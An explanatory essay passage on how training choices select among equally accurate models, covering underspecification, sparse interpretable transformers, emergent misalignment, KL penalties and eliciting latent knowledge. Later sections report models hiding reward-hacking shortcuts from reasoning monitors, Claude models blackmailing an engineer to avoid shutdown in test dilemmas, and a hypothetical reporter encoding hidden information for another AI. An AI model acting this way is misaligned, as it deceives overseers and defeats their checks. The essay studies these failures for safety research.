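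One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. Suppose the difference is 0.2 per day.

| β | D | Early growth rate | Share of the population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 days | 0.2 | 30% |
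| 0.7 | 2 days | 0.2 | 4.5% |

Both settings fit the early weeks, and more early data wouldn't distinguish between them. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious.

They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, varying only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network already trained on 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

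| Test images | ResNet-50 | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The copies differed more than ten times as much on some of the altered images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images did not clearly indicate which copies would do best on the altered ones. The random seed determined how well each copy handled the altered images, which matters in use but which nobody had chosen.

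The seed accounts for only a small part of the failure, though. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50 networks' accuracy by 56 percentage points on average, and the networks differed from one another by only a few points. Most of the drop is common to all of them, so it reflects a preference built into the whole training procedure. Changing the seed is also only a small change, and other changes to the procedure might reveal larger differences.

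Models built for practical applications gave similar results. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. The BERT experiment used five pretraining runs, each fine-tuned 20 times. On a task that scores how similar two sentences are, the correlation between the models' scores and human scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between the models' gender associations for jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some copies had learned to rely on gender much more than others, and the standard test didn't show this difference.

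Choosing the minimum-norm solution does not protect a network against small shifts of its inputs. D'Amour and colleagues analysed networks with a random, fixed first layer, where training finds the second-layer weights with the smallest norm that fit the data exactly. Two such networks with different first layers have practically the same test error, but for each network some small shift of the inputs roughly triples its error and hardly affects the other's.

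Underspecification in one respect supports the argument for a large model. When copies of a model score equally well on the usual test but differ elsewhere, some already perform better elsewhere without being less accurate on that test. A suitable regulariser could select these copies, provided the designer knows what behaviour to select for and has a test for it. Sometimes, however, the most accurate model on the training source has to use a misleading clue, such as the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious moles. Every well-trained model then has the same fault, and removing it reduces accuracy on that source.

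### Changing the bias through the activation function

If a preference for simplicity is wrong for a task, a designer can try to replace it. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried this by changing the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs. The usual choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They built on earlier work that had traced much of the simplicity preference to ReLU.

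They represented the activation function by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines, and learned these values in two nested loops. The inner loop trains a network with a fixed activation function. The outer loop adjusts the function to reduce the network's loss on validation data, then starts again with new random weights and a new split of the data. Others can reuse the resulting function in ordinary training.

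For image classification, the search that started from ReLU found a function very close to GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that was already widely used, and accuracy barely improved. The gains were larger on other tasks.

- When networks had to predict the digit in an image as a number instead of choosing one of ten classes, learned functions clearly improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.
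- On 16 tabular data sets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees. Learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied from one data set to another, and for some of them ReLU was already close to it.
- On 22 arithmetic-like tasks, average accuracy was 19.9% with ReLU and 61.5% with a single activation function learned on all the tasks together. For addition on a clock face, learned functions sped up training about tenfold and practically removed the delay known as grokking.

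Teney and colleagues conclude that the simplicity preference of ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but not for every task. They used small fully connected networks, so larger modern architectures may already correct some of these weaknesses in other ways. Complexity also doesn't fully explain accuracy, since on one image data set, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions differed in accuracy at the same measured complexity.

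Teney and colleagues also returned to the combined images of digits and photographs, this time with ten classes. With ReLU, the network used only the digits, and its accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation function learned for the photographs shifted the network partly towards them. With enough further training, the network went back to relying mainly on the digits, so early stopping was still necessary. Learning that function also required validation images in which the digit was random and only the photograph predicted the label, because the ambiguous training images alone could not have shown which feature to prefer.

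## Steering towards interpretable and well-behaved solutions

Teney and colleagues could tell which feature their network used because they had images in which only one feature was informative. Some preferences can't be tested this way. A designer may want a model whose workings people can follow, or one that behaves well in situations nobody has tried, and test accuracy doesn't measure either property.

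Premise 2 carries over easily, because the work on underspecification showed that equally accurate models can differ greatly in other ways. The other premises are harder to extend. The large model must contain a solution with the desired property, and training must find it. A regulariser can act only on something a computer can measure, which may be a poor stand-in for what the designer wants.

### Sets of equally good models

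The statistician Leo Breiman used "Rashomon effect" for the common situation in which many different models describe the same data about equally well. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) defines the Rashomon set as the models that perform almost as well as the best one on the training data, and measures the effect by the set's volume. It examines whether we can show that the set contains an interpretable or fair model before searching for one.

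Cynthia Rudin and colleagues argue in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) that we often can. They report that noisy data tend to produce large Rashomon sets, and that large sets tend to go with the existence of models that are both simple and accurate. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) sets out the reasoning:

1. Noise makes many models about equally good.
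2. If there are enough of them, they probably include a whole ball of neighbouring functions.
3. If every complex function has a simple one close to it, the ball contains a simple function.

In the running example, suppose we call a model simple if both its weights are multiples of 0.3. Every point in the plane is then within 0.22 of a simple model. If the observation is noisy and we accept any prediction within 0.5 of 5, the acceptable weights form a strip that extends 0.22 on either side of the line w1 + 2·w2 = 5, so the strip must contain a simple model. If we accept only predictions within 0.05 of 5, the strip contains no simple models, because their predictions are multiples of 0.3 and the nearest to 5 is 5.1.

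The argument supports the first half of premise 1, that the large model contains the preferred solution. But it doesn't favour using a large model, because a designer who expects a simple, accurate model to exist can search the small class directly. The argument also depends on noise, and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* warns that the effect may be weaker in problems without noise. Much of what a language model has to learn is noise-free. For example, a string in computer code that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one.

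### Language models with few connections

Single neurons in a trained network usually respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to work out how the network computes its answers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the most direct attempt to train a readable language model. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections.

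After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. This limits the model itself, because it rules out every function that needs more nonzero weights. But training determines which weights stay nonzero, so the designer doesn't have to know in advance which connections matter.

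To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they froze some units at their average activity and searched for the smallest circuit of remaining units that still reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer. They counted the connections in each circuit and took the geometric mean over the tasks.

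The circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary, dense model with a similar loss on Python code. Removing only the units in a circuit badly damaged performance on the circuit's task, so the rest of the network did not duplicate its computation.

Small circuits could still be unreadable, and Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". They therefore spent about a day studying each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. The circuit for closing a string has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the quotation mark type to the end of the string.

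The circuit for nested lists gave better evidence of understanding than a small connection count, because it led to a correct prediction about new inputs. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If that is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The whole model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

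When Gao and colleagues allowed fewer nonzero weights in a model of fixed size, its circuits became smaller but its predictions got worse. When they widened the model and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the circuits became smaller and the predictions improved. A wider model can represent more because there are more places to put the same number of weights. For example, there are 70 ways to place four nonzero weights among eight positions, but 1,820 ways to place them among sixteen. Each neuron also has fewer connections on average. These results are good evidence that premise 1 can hold for interpretability, at least for small models.

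Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had not scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect sparse models to become as capable as leading models. Circuits for harder tasks still contained units that served several purposes.

Some researchers hope to use sparse models to explain dense ones, by training a sparse model together with maps that translate between its activity and a dense model's. In early tests, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other type.

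*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports the main result with a different measure. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in dense models.

### Narrow and general misalignment

Good behaviour is harder to measure than the number of connections in a model. One experiment studied it by comparing two solutions that fit the same training data but behave very differently on other inputs. Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one subject, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) asked why fine-tuning on bad medical advice doesn't produce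 a model that gives such advice but otherwise behaves normally.

They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects did not separate bad medical advice from general misalignment. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. General misalignment disappeared only when the bad advice was cut to about a twelfth of the data, and at that level the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

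A penalty worked much better. It used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p, q) = sum over all answers of p(answer) × ln(p(answer)/q(answer)).

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same. If a model gave two answers equal probability and now gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37. Turner and colleagues penalised the divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original on questions about subjects other than medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. This narrow solution was also available to ordinary fine-tuning, which did not find it.

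They then compared the narrow and general solutions in three small kinds of fine-tuning, two of them low-rank adapters. The general solution had a lower loss on the medical training data, reached it with smaller weights, and lost less accuracy when they added noise to those weights. When they removed the penalty from a narrowly misaligned model and kept training it, it became generally misaligned.

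A model with two weights shows why the narrow solution can need larger weights. Let g be a change that affects advice on every subject, and m a change that affects only medical advice. Suppose the training data require

g + 0.5·m = 1,

where the 0.5 means that the conditional change has less effect for its size. The exact fit with the smallest squared weights is g = 0.8 and m = 0.4, so most of the change spreads to other subjects. Adding a penalty of 99·g² for changes elsewhere moves the solution to g = 0.04 and m = 1.92. The medical advice is just as bad, but the squared length of the weights is 4.6 times as large.

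In this small model both solutions fit exactly, so plain gradient descent would stay at the narrow one after the penalty was removed. The real model did not stay there, probably because its general solution also had the lower training loss. In a reply to comments on the work, one of its authors suggests a reason for the lower loss. A narrowly misaligned model has to recognise that a question is medical, and its rare failures to do so add a lot to its loss. Suppose the general model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 on all of ten questions, while the narrow model gives it 0.95 on nine and 0.05 on the tenth. The average losses are 0.11 and 0.35, so the general model has the lower loss even though the narrow one does better on nine of the ten questions. This explanation is still a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why bad medical advice and other kinds of misbehaviour are closely related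 in language models.

The penalty had to be strong. With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers in the general test but became generally misaligned when Turner and colleagues scaled up the fine-tuned weights. These models had learned the general change, but the penalty had kept it too small to show in the test. A designer who relied on the test alone would have accepted them.

### How general is the general solution?

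Later work suggests that the breadth of the misalignment depends heavily on the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the original model's internal activity to measure how close 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set.

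The form of the examples also had a large effect. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, changed the rate of misalignment even though the content stayed the same. The rate was 52.5% lower on average with the form that caused less misalignment. In one model, fine-tuning on medical advice and fine-tuning on financial advice produced similar internal directions associated with misalignment (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). These results count against the idea that all such data sets activate a single "evil" direction.

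*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the phenomenon sensitive to even more superficial features. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once. When the lengths were equal, models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

These results don't invalidate the comparison by Turner and colleagues, which held the medical data fixed. But they mean that the solution that is easiest for a model to learn may differ between data sets, and a regulariser tuned on one may not suit another.

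### Where to measure the divergence

The KL penalty worked for Turner and colleagues because they applied it outside the subject they wanted the model to learn. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the version that a company offering fine-tuning could most easily use. It needs no extra data because it measures the divergence on the customer's own training examples:

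loss on the new data + λ·KL(new model, original model).

This prevented general misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. It did poorly on a harmless arithmetic task that required answers very different from the original model's.

In the two-weight model, the change in behaviour on medical questions is g + 0.5·m, so penalising that change makes the model fit the data less closely but doesn't favour m over g. If the penalty is as strong as the squared error, the best solution has g = 0.4 and m = 0.2. Both weights are half what they would be without the penalty, so the same proportion of the change still spreads to other subjects.

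Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by adding training data instead of a penalty. They scored ordinary question-and-answer examples by how much higher the loss on the answer was for several deliberately misaligned models than for an aligned model. Losses of 1.5 and 1.0 would give a score of about 0.5. They then removed refusals, which had made the model's answers less coherent, and mixed the highest-scoring examples into the fine-tuning data. This prevented general misalignment without blocking what the customer wanted to teach. The generally misaligned solution fits the added examples poorly, so the method shrinks the set of solutions that fit the data instead of ranking the solutions within it.

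### Divergence penalties in learning from human feedback

The same penalty has a standard place in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to turn a language model into an assistant. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as central to the method. Developers collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict these judgements, and then train the language model to maximise

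average reward − β·KL(new model, original model).

The reward model is a stand-in for human approval and can be badly wrong about answers unlike those it learned from. The penalty keeps the language model close to the original, so that it mostly produces answers the reward model can judge. If the language model could represent any set of probabilities, the best solution would give each answer a probability proportional to

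original probability × exp(reward/β).

The original model acts as a prior, and β determines how much reward it takes to outweigh that prior. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the third is nonsense that the reward model rates very highly.

| Answer | Reward | Original model | β = 3 | β = 1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 0 | 70% | 62% | 41% | 0.3% |
| Good | 1 | 29% | 36% | 47% | 3.5% |
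| Nonsense | 3 | 1% | 2% | 12% | 96% |

The model hardly improves when the penalty is strong, and it produces almost nothing but nonsense when the penalty is weak. Even the best setting, β = 0.84, gives the good answer a probability of only 47%. The penalty limits the damage from a bad reward, but only correcting the reward, not changing β, can make the good answer rank first for the right reason.

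### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets developers check it for signs of misbehaviour. One kind is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut the developers did not intend, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Penalising any shortcut that appears in the reasoning might seem sensible.

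*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google, not part of any production model, that did this by accident. Over the course of training, open talk of shortcuts in the reasoning, measured by the frequency of words related to hacking, fell by 61%. But features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

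If those features track the number of shortcuts, every 1,000 shortcuts at the start became 1,260 by the end. Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning fell from 888 to about 801, while unmentioned ones rose from 112 to about 459. On this rough count, the 61% drop in hacking-related words greatly overstates the improvement even in openly discussed shortcuts.

A simple calculation shows why training can lead a model to hide its shortcuts instead of giving them up. Suppose each shortcut earns an extra reward of 1, and each one mentioned in the model's reasoning incurs a penalty of 2. A model that mentions all its shortcuts loses a net 1 each time. If it stopped taking them, it would avoid the penalty but earn no extra reward. If it kept taking them without mentioning them, it would avoid the penalty and still earn 1 each time.

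Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Google takes the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The regulariser determined the solution, as premise 3 requires, but premise 4 failed because what the penalty measured diverged from what the designers cared about. The damage was worse than that of an ordinary wrong choice because the penalty also weakened the evidence that would have revealed the mistake.

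### Training that carries over beyond the test

Training directly on a test of good behaviour can mislead in a similar way. Anthropic's researchers had found that Claude models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of preventing this. Their main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour in three dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

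They first trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar dilemma and did nothing wrong. The other data sets in the table contain different kinds of examples.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
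| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last data set differs most from the test, because the person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. It worked as well as a data set 28 times its size that closely resembled the test. This result depended on the quality of the advice. The rate of misbehaviour was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why).

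More importantly, the model trained on advice did best overall in a separate audit that covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the test lowered the test score without a matching improvement in the audit. Such training can therefore leave most of the misbehaviour in place while making a test useless for detecting it.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Neither resembled the test, but a large collection of both cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, the improvement from the constitution documents and high-quality conversations persisted through later reinforcement learning.

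Several rules fit the same examples of good behaviour in a dilemma. A model could learn to avoid certain actions in stories of a certain kind, or it could learn the reasons for avoiding them. Changing the examples changed which rule it learned, without adding a penalty or changing the model. But nobody has shown why the reasons carry over to other situations. Kutasov and colleagues say they lack a full explanation, their tests cover a limited set of failures, and their methods would not stop a model from learning to hack its rewards if training encouraged it.

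In emergent misalignment, 6,000 bad examples from one subject changed a model's behaviour on many others, whereas the 10,000 good examples here had little effect even on dilemmas much like those in the examples. Designers can't assume that a narrow data set will lead to a narrow solution or to a broad one, so they need tests that differ from the training data.

### Regularisers for an honest reporter

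Such tests are impossible when people can't tell whether an answer is right. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, ask whether a regulariser could still select an honest model.

ARC's main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the cameras, the forecast video would look normal, but the predictor's internal activity could still contain the information that the diamond is gone. ARC wants to train a second network, the reporter, to read this activity and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

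People can label only the cases they understand, and at least two reporters fit all those labels. The direct translator reports what the predictor's activity implies about the diamond, while the human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. They disagree only when the video is misleading, and no correct labels exist for those cases. The solutions of the two-weight model likewise agree at (1, 2) and differ at (1, 0), but here nobody can ever observe the correct output where the reporters differ.

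ARC considered several properties that might distinguish the two reporters, and looked for a case in which each would fail.

| Penalise a reporter for | Why this might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It doesn't need a model of how people think | The predictor's concepts may be so unlike ours that translating them is more complex than modelling a person |
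| Computing time | The predictor has already worked out what happened | Translation may take longer than imitating a person's quick judgement |
| Relying on what the cameras will show | It can read the state of the vault directly | The human simulator can recompute the video from the state of the vault |
| Inconsistent answers | People make mistakes that contradict each other | The human simulator can describe a consistent world that is false |

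The first counterexample resembles the crossover between memorising and generalising circuits in grokking. Suppose the human simulator needs 10,000 rules to model human judgement, while the honest reporter needs one rule to translate each of the predictor's concepts. A complexity penalty would favour the honest reporter when the predictor has 1,000 concepts, but the human simulator when it has a million. The penalty would then work in early tests and fail as predictors became more capable.

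ARC deliberately looks for the worst case, so one plausible story of failure is enough for it to reject a proposal. The counterexamples show that none of these penalties is guaranteed to work, but not how often each would fail in practice. A combination might work on real networks.

ARC invited further proposals in early 2022 and published counterexamples to many of them. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers help another AI with a task that depends on the true state of the vault, since the human simulator's answers should be less useful when the video is misleading. But a reporter could give the answers a person would expect and encode the missing information in their details, where only the other AI could find it.

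Experiments on language models have since tested the consistency idea. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a simple classifier, or probe, on a model's internal activity without any labels. For each question, the probe gives a probability p that "yes" is right and a probability q that "no" is right, and training minimises

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

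The first term makes the two probabilities consistent, and the second rules out answering 50% to everything. The probe often found the right answers, but properties other than truth also give zero loss. For example, a probe that detects whether the question mentions an animal gives p = 1 and q = 0 when it does, and p = 0 and q = 1 when it doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that the same is true of any yes-or-no property of the question. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to the prompts, the method could pick out Alice's opinion instead of the truth.

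Training with labels on easy cases gave better results. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt, then trained probes to find the right answers in the models' internal activity. They measured how well each probe ranked true statements above false ones, and compared this with the gap between the models' own truthful and untruthful answers. The best probe recovered 89% of that gap, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. The probe was linear, and so a very simple reporter, which suggests that simplicity did mostly favour the truth in these models. But these models used concepts that people share, and ARC's first counterexample concerns a predictor that uses concepts people don't share.
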